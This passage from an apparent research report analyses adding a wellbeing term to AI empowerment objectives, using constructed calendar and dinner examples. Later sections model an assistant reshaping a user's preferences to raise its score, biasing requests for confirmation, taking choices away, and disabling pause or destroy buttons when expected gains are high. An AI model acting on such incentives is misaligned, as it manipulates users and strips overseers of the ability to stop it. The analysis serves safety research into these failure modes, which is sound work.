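Fletcher answers the charge that objective lists are arbitrary by pointing out that every theory of welfare leaves some basic claim about what is good unexplained. A hedonist, for example, can't explain why pleasure is good for people. This is a fair defense of the theory, but a designer has to choose one list for many users, most of whom have never heard of the theory.

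This makes paternalism a serious worry. Fletcher replies that a list covers only what is good for people, and that this doesn't entitle anyone to impose those goods on them. That reply works for a philosopher, but an assistant that maximizes the goods on a list acts to bring them about. If play has a high enough weight, the assistant will try to get a contented workaholic to take up tennis.

London and Heidari would allow an assistant to override someone only under four strict conditions. The assistant must know what the person would choose on reflection, the person must be unaware of a fact that would change their mind, there must be no way to tell them, and the intervention must not do them more harm than it prevents. Pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train meets all four. Cancelling someone's evening class so that they can play does not, because the assistant could mention the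 free evening instead. London and Heidari most readily accept restrictions that people set for themselves, such as a limit on their time on social media. Someone could also ask an assistant to hold back work messages after eight.

A list written in one place may also fit badly elsewhere. Defenders can answer that the items are broad. Ridge describes the disposition to play games as robust across cultures, and Tasioulas points to the right to play in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. London and Heidari set the same minimums for every society, though they allow a lower one where a severe disability puts the usual level out of reach. They represent society through $s$, which affects what a person needs to reach the minimum. A right to play could then mean a football pitch in one town and an afternoon without chores in another.

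This answer is more convincing for the names of the goods than for the indicators, because someone still has to decide which activities count. Suits was willing to call it play when a soldier neglects his post for religious contemplation purely for its own sake. Ridge notes that believers might find that description sacrilegious. A designer who agreed with Suits would record an hour of prayer as play, and one who agreed with Ridge would not, so a devout person's week could fall above or below the minimum depending on who wrote the indicator. Asking people to choose and weight the items themselves would settle some of these disputes, but would also make the term partly preference-based.

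## The preference-based version: letting people's choices set the credit

On a preference-based account, leisure adds to a person's wellbeing to the extent that the person wants it. The assistant can infer how much credit to give leisure from what people choose or say they would choose, so its designer doesn't have to decide whether play belongs on a list of goods or how much a pleasant hour is worth.

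### Weighting goals by what a person seems to want

Heitzig and Potham briefly suggest how to do this within their own measure. Goal-attainment power adds up a person's chances of attaining each possible goal and treats all goals alike. They propose replacing the plain sum with an expected value, so that goals the person probably holds count for more, and updating the probabilities as the assistant observes the person. They don't write out the new formula. In the earlier version of the measure, though, Heitzig and Potham note that the sum is the same as an average multiplied by the number of goals, which suggests

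$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \left( N \sum_g p_t(g)\, C_g(s)^{\zeta} \right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible goals, $C_g$ is the chance of attaining goal $g$, and $p_t(g)$ is the probability, in the assistant's view at time $t$, that the person holds it. If every goal has probability $1/N$, this is the original measure. One way to write the update is

$$p_{t+1}(g) \propto p_t(g)\, \pi_h(a_t \mid s_t, g)^{\kappa}$$

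where $\pi_h$ is how likely someone with goal $g$ would be to do what the person just did, and $\kappa$ is a learning rate. With $\kappa = 0$ the assistant never learns and stays goal-agnostic. With $\kappa = 1$ it follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Heitzig and Potham also mention an unlearning rate, which could pull the probabilities back towards equality over time. By adjusting the two rates, a designer could move by degrees from a purely empowering agent to one that pursues the person's inferred goals.

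In a hypothetical case with four possible goals, the assistant can fill a person's evenings with courses or leave them free. The table gives the chance of reaching each goal.

| Goal | Evenings filled with courses | Evenings left free |
|---|---|---|
| Regular evenings with friends | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bookkeeping certificate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A better flat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Running a half-marathon | 0.6 | 0.6 |

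With equal probabilities and $\zeta = 2$, the courses win:

$$\text{courses: } \log_2 2.06 = 1.04 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{free: } \log_2 1.78 = 0.83 \text{ bits}$$

If evenings with friends have probability 0.7 and the other goals 0.1 each, the free evenings win easily:

$$\text{courses: } \log_2 1.42 = 0.51 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{free: } \log_2 2.66 = 1.41 \text{ bits}$$

The order changes when the probability that the person wants evenings with friends passes one third. Suppose someone with that goal is twice as likely to skip a class to see friends as someone with any of the other goals. At $\kappa = 1$, one skipped class raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.4, which is enough to change the order, and three raise it to 0.73. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the first skipped class raises it only to 0.32, so the assistant keeps booking courses until the person skips a second.

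Learning also makes the original list of goals matter less. Heitzig and Potham warn that a goal set can distort the measure if it splits some goals more finely than others. If the designer had listed three kinds of bookkeeping certificate instead of one, friends would start with a weight of one sixth, and the assistant would need to see two skipped classes instead of one. With fixed equal weights, it would never correct the distortion.

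The drawback is that the assistant now has a belief about what the person wants, and this belief can go wrong in the same way that goal inference did in the grid experiments. The new measure also violates Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom, under which it makes no difference which goals a person can attain.

A goal still gets most of its credit for being within reach. In the earlier calculation with 32 goals, sitting down to dinner added about a thousandth of a bit. Giving the dinner probability 0.7 raises this to about 0.02 bits. So the assistant would protect the free evening but have little reason to care whether the person uses it. That may be acceptable, since on this account the person decides whether to go.

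### How much people want to feel good

How much credit people's choices would give leisure depends on how closely those choices follow what they expect to enjoy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical decisions to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One decision was between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6. For each decision, most respondents said which option would make them happier (or more satisfied with life) and which they would choose.

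The two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they disagreed, they tended to do so in the same direction.

| First option or second option | Respondents | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being near friends or earning more | Patients | 14% | 2% |
| More sleep or earning more | Patients | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or earning more | Students | 23% | 1% |
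| More time or more money | Students | 14% | 5% |
| A sociable college or a selective one | Students | 22% | 3% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | Students | 35% | 3% |
| Sleeping or socializing | Students | 17% | 6% |

The student figures leave out people who expected no difference in happiness. As a check, the students also chose between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment was at stake. Only 5% gave conflicting answers.

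When the alternative was money or a career, a term based on these choices would therefore give friends and free time less credit than one based on expected happiness. It wouldn't always give leisure less credit, since the students chose to socialize more often than they expected it to make them happier.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students about other consequences of each option. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped explain choices, though expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. Control is the closest of these to empowerment, so some people would apparently give up a little happiness for the control that an option count protects.

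Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Would You Choose to Be Happy?* They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between a life high in happiness and one high in something else, such as income, health or career success. Most chose the happier life, but many chose health over happiness. The choices were hypothetical, and people may act differently when facing real ones.

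### Weights from stated trade-offs

A designer could use such choices to set weights for many parts of wellbeing at once. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, start from the approximation

$$\Delta u \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial u}{\partial w_j}\, \Delta w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the level of one aspect of a person's life, such as their health, and $u$ is how good the life is by that person's own preferences. The derivative is the weight, which is how much a little more of that aspect is worth to them. Economists can take the weights of ordinary goods from prices, but nobody sells a sense of purpose, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated the weights from a survey:

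1. They compiled 136 aspects from work in philosophy, psychology and economics.
2. They showed 4,608 Americans pairs of options that differed over the next four years in two to six randomly chosen aspects. One option might rate "much higher" on health and the other "somewhat higher" on freedom.
3. Respondents reported which option they preferred and how strongly.
4. A regression across all the answers gave each aspect a weight.

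The overall wellbeing of the respondent and their family had the largest weight, 0.46. Switching that aspect from much higher in one option to much higher in the other moved the average answer by 46% of the scale. The table shows where some other aspects ranked among the 108 that could apply to anyone.

| Aspect | Rank |
|---|---|
| Being a good, moral person | 4 |
| Freedom of choice | 9 |
| A meaningful life | 10 |
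| Life satisfaction | 11 |
| How happy you feel | 39 |
| Freedom from stress | 45 |
| Quality of sleep | 77 |
| Enjoyment of winning, competing and facing challenges | 108 |

Freedom of choice ranks well above felt happiness, so these respondents would probably not want an assistant to drop the option count and maximize mood. The weight on freedom was at least 0.32 and the weight on feeling happy was between 0.25 and 0.28. These weights don't determine the exchange rate $\lambda$, because nobody knows how many bits "much higher" freedom is, or how many point-hours "much higher" happiness is. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that an ideal survey would describe each aspect in its own units. A designer could then ask people whether they would give up one open yes-or-no decision for, say, two more enjoyable evenings a month.

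If the wellbeing term includes freedom of choice and the objective also includes empowerment, the assistant counts the same options twice. The designer would have to remove freedom from one of the two terms.

The last row counts against games. It may have ranked low partly because respondents took it to mean beating other people, since social status, power over others and high relative income also came near the bottom. Much other evidence suggests that people do care about status, so Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents described the preferences they would like to have. They don't regard this as a clear flaw, since considered preferences may be a better guide to welfare than impulses. But it could reduce the credit leisure gets, because they acknowledge that their questions may have put people in a deliberative mood and led them to give feelings less weight than they do in everyday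 life.

The weights also hold only near the life a person has now. Someone who answers after a month of overtime will put a high weight on rest, and an assistant that kept using that weight would go on clearing their evenings after they had enough free time. Benjamin and colleagues show that if people have the usual diminishing returns, a fall in the weighted total means the person is worse off, however large the change, but a rise doesn't guarantee that they are better off. So an assistant could use old weights to advise against early retirement, for example, but not to recommend it.

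A personal assistant would need weights for one person, but these estimates pool answers from thousands of people. Each respondent made only 11 choices about their own life, far too few to estimate more than a hundred weights.

### Reading goals from an imperfect chooser

Over a third of the students expected to be happier following an interest but chose the practical career, which could be a mistake. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people predict their own happiness poorly and overrate income in particular, so they choose badly if their goal is happiness. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes measures of felt wellbeing, such as the U-index, as one response to people choosing inconsistently and failing to learn from experience. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists have instead misread what people want.

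Poor prediction can't fully explain these students' choice, because they went against their own predictions. Either they gave in to something, such as parental pressure, or they care about more than happiness. The assistant can't tell which, because it sees only that they chose the career.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that more observation would not settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The assistant observes only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. If someone plays a phone game every evening and never calls their friends, for example, the assistant observes that behaviour but not the $R$ and $p$ that produced it.

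| What the person might want | How they would have to choose |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To see friends | Badly, because the phone is always at hand |
| To avoid everything they do | By picking the worst option every time |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

All four accounts predict that the person will spend their evenings the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with the right planner, even if the assistant knows what the person would do in every situation. If the assistant assumes nothing about the planner, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever it does.

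Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours the absurd ones. The first, third and fourth accounts need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while the second is longer because it also needs a realistic theory of temptation. And for any sensible account there is another of about the same length with every want and every tendency reversed. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of an explanation depends on the programming language used. But it's hard to think of a natural choice of language in which a full account of human weakness is shorter than a description of what people do.

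The four-goal case had the same difficulty. The assistant learned from the skipped classes only because it modeled skipping as twice as likely for someone who wanted evenings with friends. If people who want the certificate give in to invitations just as often, the assistant learns nothing from three skipped classes. If they give in more often, those classes are evidence that the person wants the certificate.

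Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a designer has to add assumptions that observing behavior can't supply. They think suitable ones exist, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. A designer might assume that people want what they still endorse a week later, which would count against the phone game if its player regrets the evenings spent on it. Or the designer might assume that people want what feels good, which would mean using the diary ratings again and making the term partly hedonic.

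### Wanting less because less is available

Even if an assistant reads a person's wants correctly, those wants may have shrunk to fit the person's circumstances. Jon Elster called such wants *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen similarly argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that people who have been deprived for a long time may adjust their desires to what seems feasible, which is one reason he preferred to judge lives by capabilities.

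The effect on leisure can be large. In another constructed case, an employer moves someone to evening shifts, which cuts their chance of regular evenings with friends to 0.1. The other three goals each have a chance of 0.5. With equal probabilities, restoring the chance for friends to 0.9 would add about 1.04 bits, so the assistant has a strong reason to help the person ask for different hours. After a year, however, the person has stopped accepting invitations, and the assistant has lowered the probability for friends to 0.05. Restoring the evenings would now add only 0.22 bits, so the assistant has much less reason to help the person regain leisure after they have lost most of it.

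An assistant that keeps equal weights avoids this problem, which seems to be one of the better arguments for staying goal-agnostic. Unlearning would also help, because if the assistant gave old evidence less weight, its probability for friends would drift back up. Relying on stated preferences would help less, since the person may sincerely say they no longer miss their friends.

Not every adjustment is a loss. Elster distinguished unnoticed adaptation from a deliberate effort to change one's own desires. Someone who takes night shifts and sets out to enjoy quiet mornings is not deceiving themselves, and an assistant that kept pushing them to get their evenings back would be a nuisance. The two cases can look the same from outside, so the assistant would have to ask how the person came to feel as they do.

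### Changing the person to suit the score

People's preferences change with their circumstances, but an assistant scored on satisfying preferences has a reason to change them deliberately. In the four-goal case, free evenings score 1.41 bits for someone who mostly wants evenings with friends. If the assistant first talked them into wanting the certificate just as much, and then enrolled them in courses, the score would be 1.47 bits, because that plan makes the certificate easier to attain and does less harm to the other goals.

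Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the general form of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their models let a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does, so a designer has to decide which version of that function to use to evaluate each moment.

In one of their examples, Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories and rates seeing one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each further one at +100. A system that scores every moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will show him the first one, because the total score is positive by the third step. Scoring by his initial preferences protects him here, but fails in an example that they adapt from Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that scores by his initial preferences makes him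 a poet and keeps him one, even though he now rates each step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in every one.

| Whose preferences count | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| The person's at the start | Locks old wants in and may leave the person miserable |
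| Those the person would have had without the AI | Can't help people improve on them, and may still lead to influence |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One privileged version of the person's | Somebody has to pick the version |
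| All the possible ones, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only doing nothing |

They also prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system of the first kind will always influence the person if it looks far enough ahead. In these cases there are two possible sets of preferences with a one-way switch between them, and the person's long-run average reward is higher after the switch. This is a problem for a combined objective, because the long horizon that lets an option count credit a dinner for keeping up a friendship also makes persuasion more worthwhile. Shortening the horizon removes some kinds of influence but favours others, such as clickbait, whose harms appear later.

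Forbidding all influence would be a poor solution for leisure, because people come to enjoy many things after being talked into them. Suppose an assistant persuades a reluctant widower to try a choir, and within a month he loves it. With suitable numbers, this case is mathematically the same as Bob's, but most people would approve of the assistant's influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same can change whether the influence seems acceptable. A designer therefore can't find the right rule from the formal model alone and also needs a view about which changes are good for people.

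They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. This is somewhat reassuring, but a friend who recommends a choir has little to gain from changing the widower's tastes and can't test thousands of ways of doing it. A system trained on his satisfaction may have an incentive to change his tastes and the ability to run those tests.

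### Keeping power intact, or modelling values

Heitzig and Potham mention another way to combine the two approaches, which limits the damage from a wrong or manipulated preference. The assistant would try to satisfy the preferences of the people it works for, but only through actions that don't reduce people's long-term power. An action is permissible if the expected future is at least as good, on Heitzig and Potham's measure, as one in which everyone's combined power stays at today's level.

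This would stop an assistant from closing off every other career to serve Derek's ambition, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from changing what Derek wants while leaving his options open. For leisure, it works like the empowerment floors discussed earlier and has the same sharp cutoff.

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Ryan Lowe, Joe Edelman and colleagues argue that rankings of options don't distinguish people's lasting values from their passing wants. They call for replacing preferences with "thick" models of value that have enough structure for a system to tell the two apart and to apply a value in situations the person has never faced. For example, if an assistant knew that someone valued being there for friends, it could suggest going to a friend's leaving party even if the person had spent every recent evening on a phone game. It could also recognize that a video call serves the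 same value when the person is ill.

This addresses adaptive preferences fairly well, since the evening-shift worker may still value friendship after they have stopped wanting to go out. It also gives the assistant some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann require, because a gap between the value and the behaviour suggests a lapse. But somebody has to decide what counts as a value and what as a passing want, and a person's love of silly games could easily be wrongly classed as a passing want. Heitzig, one of the co-authors, and Potham also extend their objection about semantic understanding to this approach. Current language models can probably discuss sensibly what someone values in an evening with friends, but they can also influence the answer, so the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe also applies to stated values.

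## Whether the specification problem returns

A wellbeing term requires a designer to write down some of what people value, which empowerment objectives try to avoid. Whichever version they choose, they have to settle five matters that a bare option count leaves open:

- Whose wellbeing counts. Dinner also affects the friends, one of whom might rather stay at home. (Options raise the same issue, since an assistant that increases its user's influence can reduce a bystander's, as Yang and colleagues found.)
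- What scale the term uses, and whether one person's 5 means the same as another's.
- What period it covers, and how quickly later wellbeing loses weight. In Heitzig and Potham's scheme, a delay lowers every action's score by the same number of bits, so differences in options keep their size. A wellbeing term discounted at 1% a day would give a dinner a year away less than 3% of its weight.
- How to measure it.
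- How many bits it is worth.

The table compares how the three versions handle these choices.

| | Hedonic | Objective-list | Preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the term | Better feelings | More of the listed goods, up to a target | Better chances of what the person wants |
| Measurement | Diaries or random prompts | Records of activities and company | Choices or stated trade-offs |
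| Scale | Point-hours | A score from 0 to 1 | Probabilities of holding each goal |
| Period | Every waking hour, added up | A week or month, to compare with the targets | Depends on which moment's wants count |
| Weight | Bits per point-hour | Bits for a full score | None, if the probabilities sit inside the power measure |
| Main value judgement | That only feelings count | The items and their weights | Which choices count as mistakes |
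| How a user can correct it | Rate more of their own hours | Change the items or weights | Tell the assistant that a choice was a lapse |

### What an empowerment objective already specifies

A defender of the wellbeing term can reply that empowerment also requires specification. The designer must choose a time horizon and a state space, meaning a description of the world that determines which outcomes count as different.

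The choice of state variables and time horizon can affect the result, as in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version of the blinking-lights case. An assistant can unlock either a board of seven irrelevant switches or the controls for four things the person might want. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so the board offers $3 \log_2 8 = 9$ bits over three steps. The controls offer only $\log_2 13$, or 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none. Over ten steps, the board would offer 30 bits and the controls about 5.4. If the designer had left the switches out of the state space, the board would have scored zero.

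In goal-attainment power, the model of how people behave even determines the length of a menu. Heitzig and Potham show that if the person's reliability in picking the right item is $\beta_h$, the assistant will probably offer about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

options. With $\zeta = 2$, someone modelled at $\beta_h = 3$ would get a list of 19 restaurants, and someone modelled at 2 would get a list of 6.

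The set of goals can also distort the measure. Heitzig and Potham offer a version that needs no list of goals because it treats every state as a possible goal, but this moves the problem to the choice of state space. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximizing goal-attainment power can manipulate the choice of its own goal set.

Parts of the specification are explicit value judgments. Heitzig and Potham's objective has a parameter $\xi$ that sets how strongly the assistant protects the people with the fewest options. At $\xi = 2$, if four people have 1 bit of power each, the assistant should never reduce one person's power to zero to increase that of the other three, however much they would gain. Heitzig and Potham also expect very large applications to raise the question of who counts as human.

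### What a value judgement adds

This reply defeats the claim that empowerment requires no specification, but it doesn't show that adding wellbeing changes nothing.

Much of what an empowerment objective specifies is factual, so observation can correct it. For example, the model behind the list of 19 restaurants implies that the person will pick the wrong one about half the time, and the assistant can test this by counting the mistakes. Observation can't show, however, that a point-hour is worth 0.2 bits or that prayer is a form of play.

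A wellbeing term also favours particular ways of living. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom rules out such favouritism, so a designer who disapproves of bingo could act on that view only by tampering with the goals or the state space. If the wellbeing term used an objective list, the designer could leave bingo off it, and every user's assistant would neglect bingo.

The difference is one of degree, because the switchboard shows that a neutral measure can also misdirect everyone. A designer cannot avoid the judgement by leaving wellbeing out, because that sets its weight to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes gives reason to doubt that zero is the cautious choice.

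### How much empowerment a wellbeing term can cost

The damage has a limit if the wellbeing term $W$ always lies in an interval of width $R$. Let $x^*$ be the plan with the most empowerment and $x_\lambda$ the plan that maximizes the weighted sum. Since no plan has a higher sum than $x_\lambda$,

$$\mathfrak{E}(x_\lambda) + \lambda W(x_\lambda) \ge \mathfrak{E}(x^*) + \lambda W(x^*)$$

and rearranging gives

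$$\mathfrak{E}(x^*) - \mathfrak{E}(x_\lambda) \le \lambda\,[W(x_\lambda) - W(x^*)] \le \lambda R$$

The assistant gives up at most $\lambda R$ bits of the empowerment it could have secured. This limit doesn't depend on $W$ being right, so it holds even if the designer picked the wrong theory of welfare or the assistant is wireheading, as long as the recorded score stays inside the interval.

The limit is loose for a hedonic term. A four-hour evening rated from 0 to 6 has a range of 24 point-hours, so at $\lambda = 0.2$ the assistant in the constructed Thursday case could give up to 4.8 of the person's 6 bits. Over 30 days of 16 waking hours, the range is 2,880 point-hours and the limit is 576 bits, which is too high to rule anything out.

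A smaller weight tightens the limit but shrinks the benefit by the same factor. To keep the month's loss below 1 bit, $\lambda$ would have to be below 1/2,880. The dinner's advantage of 8 point-hours would then be worth less than 0.003 bits, and almost any course would outweigh it. Averaging the ratings over the month doesn't help either, since it divides both the range and the dinner's advantage by the same number.

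Narrowing the range works better. Suppose the assistant earns credit only for improving on the person's usual month, and only up to 24 point-hours. At $\lambda = 0.15$, a dinner is still worth 1.2 bits, enough for the assistant to choose it over the course, and the assistant would give up at most 3.6 bits of empowerment for wellbeing over the whole month. The drawback is that a fourth dinner of this kind earns nothing. Making a terrible month slightly less terrible also earns nothing, because the month would still be worse than usual.

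An objective-list score already has a range of 1, so its weight limits how much empowerment an agent will give up to raise it. If a full score adds 2 bits to the objective, the agent will never give up more than 2 bits of empowerment for it.

The version that puts probabilities on goals has no $\lambda$, but a similar argument applies. The probabilities multiply each goal's contribution by a factor between $N p_{\min}$ and $N p_{\max}$, where $N$ is the number of goals. Maximizing the weighted measure therefore gives up at most

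$$\log_2 \frac{p_{\max}}{p_{\min}}$$

bits of the unweighted one. In the earlier case with four goals and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, this is 2.8 bits, although choosing free evenings actually cost only 0.2. A designer could keep the loss below 2 bits by never letting one goal become more than four times as probable as another.

All these limits protect empowerment or power as the system measures it. In the switchboard case, an assistant that stays within one bit of the maximum has secured at least 8 bits for a person who can't attain any goal. A small weight on wellbeing makes this worse. The board scores 5.3 bits more than the controls, so the assistant must choose the board whenever $\lambda R$ is below 5.3, however much happier the controls would make the person. A larger weight would let the wellbeing term outweigh the faulty count.

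Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a check that could catch such a fault. A designer uses records of use to compare how often people reach the goal they were pursuing with how often they would reach it by chance. The first figure would be zero on the switchboard. The check requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing. They recommend it only for monitoring, because training a system on the measurement would corrupt the measurement.

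### Asking before acting

Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective leads an assistant to ask for confirmation and, usually, to accept a pause. Both behaviours depend on the assistant having no stake in what the person chooses.

In their model of confirmation, a person wants A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant decides in advance how many matching answers to require. Each answer takes one step, and each step of delay costs 1%. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the assistant acts on the first answer, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks for one. (The earlier version of the model didn't count the time taken by the final, successful round, and recommended two.)

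Now suppose that A is the dinner, B is the course, and the assistant believes the dinner is better by 8 point-hours. It could act on "dinner" at once but ask for confirmation of "course". Ignoring delay, this gives the person about 0.14 bits less power than confirming both. Some mistaken answers also lead to dinners, which raises the chance of a dinner by about 5 percentage points if the person is equally likely to want either. The bias increases the assistant's objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.36.

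The assistant might also take the choice away. Leaving both evenings available is worth 1 bit more than booking one of them. If the person would pick the course with probability $q$, booking the dinner regardless gains $8q$ point-hours on average. The assistant therefore leaves the choice open only if

$$q < \frac{1}{8\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$ the threshold is 62.5%. The assistant's reason not to let the person choose the course gets stronger as it becomes surer that they want it. Heitzig and Potham's assistant obeys a confirmed order because otherwise the person could not attain the goal. With a wellbeing term, that reason to obey still counts, but enough point-hours can outweigh it.

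A goal-agnostic assistant doesn't always defer to people either. Heitzig and Potham expect theirs to withhold the means of self-harm from someone likely to use them, because an injury would reduce that person's power later. But it has no similar reason to object to someone taking a bookkeeping course.

A designer could let the wellbeing term influence what the assistant suggests but not whether it carries out a confirmed order. The designer would have to impose this rule from outside the objective. Heitzig and Potham prove that, under idealized conditions, their assistant would commit to a fixed policy, because people plan better when they know how it will react. But it would choose the policy that scores best, and with a large enough wellbeing term, that could be the one that always books dinner.

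### Accepting a pause

The result about pausing was conditional from the start. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person has $d$ more bits of power while the assistant is running than while it is paused. A working pause button gives the person an extra yes-or-no choice, worth 1 bit. If the assistant expects them to press it with probability $p$ at each step, and $\gamma$ is its discount factor, it leaves the button working roughly when

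$$p\,\gamma\,d < 1$$

With $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this means a probability below about 10%. The threshold for leaving a destroy button working is far lower, because the loss would be permanent. With the same numbers and a 5% chance of a pause, the approximation has the assistant disable the destroy button unless the chance that the button is used is below about one in a thousand per step.

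If the assistant also expects to add $w$ point-hours per step while it is running, the same reasoning gives

$$p\,\gamma\,(d + \lambda w) < 1$$

Suppose a step is one day and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Replacing television and housework with time with friends added 2.2 point-hours to the hypothetical day from the Texas survey, which lowers the threshold for $p$ only from 10.1% to 9.7%. A drug that held the person at the top of the scale would add 46.8 point-hours and lower the threshold to 5.2%. So the wellbeing term barely weakens the pause button when the gains are ordinary, but it weakens the button more when the assistant has found an extreme way to raise its score, which is when the person most needs it.

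One remedy is to credit the assistant with the wellbeing it expected to produce during a pause, so that the wellbeing term gives it no reason to resist being paused. Another builds on Heitzig and Potham's suggestion to make the assistant plan for the chance that it breaks down. The assistant would then prefer help that lasts without it, such as introducing someone to a choir, which would keep both $d$ and $w$ small.

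### Soft maximization as a safeguard

Heitzig and Potham's assistant uses soft maximization, choosing an action that scores $Q$ bits with probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$. This guards against whatever the measure of power misses and keeps the assistant exploring, which improves its model of the world.

The test of this approach used a small simulated grid where a locked door stood between a person and the goal. With $\beta = 5$ and every open square as a possible goal, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside in all five training runs. So softening the choice didn't stop the assistant from being useful. The experiment can't show whether softening the choice prevents harm, because helping the person through the door was also the best way to raise the score.

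With a wellbeing term, $Q$ becomes $\mathfrak{E} + \lambda W$. Softness lowers the expected score only slightly if there are few plans. With $n$ plans, the expected score is at most $\log_2(n)/\beta$ bits below the maximum, which is 0.6 bits for eight plans and $\beta = 5$.

Softness protects against small errors in the score but hardly against large ones. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the dinner beats the course by 0.6 bits, so with $\beta = 5$ the assistant picks the dinner eight times as often. If the designer slightly overrated dinners, the assistant still sometimes picks the course. But thirty days on the drug would score about 275 bits more than ordinary life, even after the person lost all 6 bits of empowerment. At a very soft $\beta$ of 0.1, the assistant would still favour the drug by more than 100 million to one. Reducing those odds to ten to one would take a $\beta$ of about 0.012, and the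 assistant would then choose between the dinner and the course almost at random.

The result also depends on how the designer lists the plans. If the assistant chooses among one dinner and fifty courses that each score the same as the original course, at $\beta = 1$ it picks the dinner only about 3% of the time, although the dinner has the highest score. Soft maximization is therefore most useful after the designer has narrowed the range of the wellbeing term and removed the extreme plans by other means.

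### Crediting leisure without a wellbeing term

Designers could instead change what the option count covers, for example by counting activities and sequences of events as outcomes, as well as end states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a goal as any set of histories that would satisfy it, such as "eat an apple after finishing the coffee". A person attains the goal as soon as nothing later could undo it. Spending Thursday with friends can then be an outcome even if it leaves no trace by the end of the month. An evening without work messages can also be an outcome, though the person attains it only when the evening is over.

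The count can then distinguish two evenings that leave the same decisions open. But it doesn't make the dinner worth more than an evening in a car park, which is also a sequence of events. It may even rank the dinner below an evening of television. Someone who can switch between eight channels every quarter of an hour for three hours has $8^{12}$ possible evenings, or 36 bits, while a dinner that lasts all evening is a single sequence. The designer would have to decide which differences between sequences matter, and if that depends on whether people enjoy the sequences, the designer must again make a judgement about wellbeing.

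Another possibility is to treat free time as a resource, like money. In *Discretionary Time* (2008), Goodin, Mahmud Rice and colleagues measure the time people are free to spend as they please, and find that it varies substantially between six rich countries and between living conditions. Discretionary time differs from the free time people actually take. In *The time-pressure illusion*, Goodin, Rice and colleagues point out that people do much more paid and unpaid work than is strictly necessary. Someone who works 55 hours a week when 35 would cover their needs has 20 discretionary hours, even if they never rest.

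Discretionary time fits an empowerment objective well, because it measures what people could do and leaves the choice to them. Eriksson, Rice and Goodin, in *Temporal aspects of life satisfaction*, found that discretionary time was at least as important as the amount of spare time for people's satisfaction with their leisure and with life as a whole. An assistant could increase it by finding someone a cheaper flat or a shorter commute, though Goodin (2017), in *Freeing Up Time*, cautions that there are limits to how far anyone can give people more control over their time.

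A measure of discretionary time gives the person who has 20 discretionary hours but never rests full credit for those hours, as the capability reading of an objective list would. The measure also depends on what counts as necessary. If visits to a sick father count, the assistant has a reason to reduce them. *Temporal Autonomy in a Laboring Society* considers the approach a great improvement on older philosophical ideals of leisure, which told people how to live, but objects that it leaves unclear whether it is desirable to have as much discretionary time as possible.

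The simplest change is to shorten the assistant's horizon. If it looks only as far as Friday, the calculation no longer includes the shop's accounts, and the course loses its advantage. But the dinner gains nothing, so the two evenings score the same and the assistant has no reason to suggest either. It would also stop protecting options that matter next month, such as having money for the rent.

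The last alternative is to let the person decide which options to use. The assistant only creates them, for instance by finding an evening when four friends are free. To remove the assistant's incentive to hoard options, the designer could score each day separately, starting from whatever the person has left that morning. Money spent on dinner the night before would then not count against the assistant.

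This approach suits an assistant that mostly answers requests, and it needs no theory of welfare. It works less well for an assistant that fills a calendar by default, which still tends to schedule a course on an empty Thursday evening unless the person objects. It also doesn't help someone who has plenty of free evenings but spends them all working.
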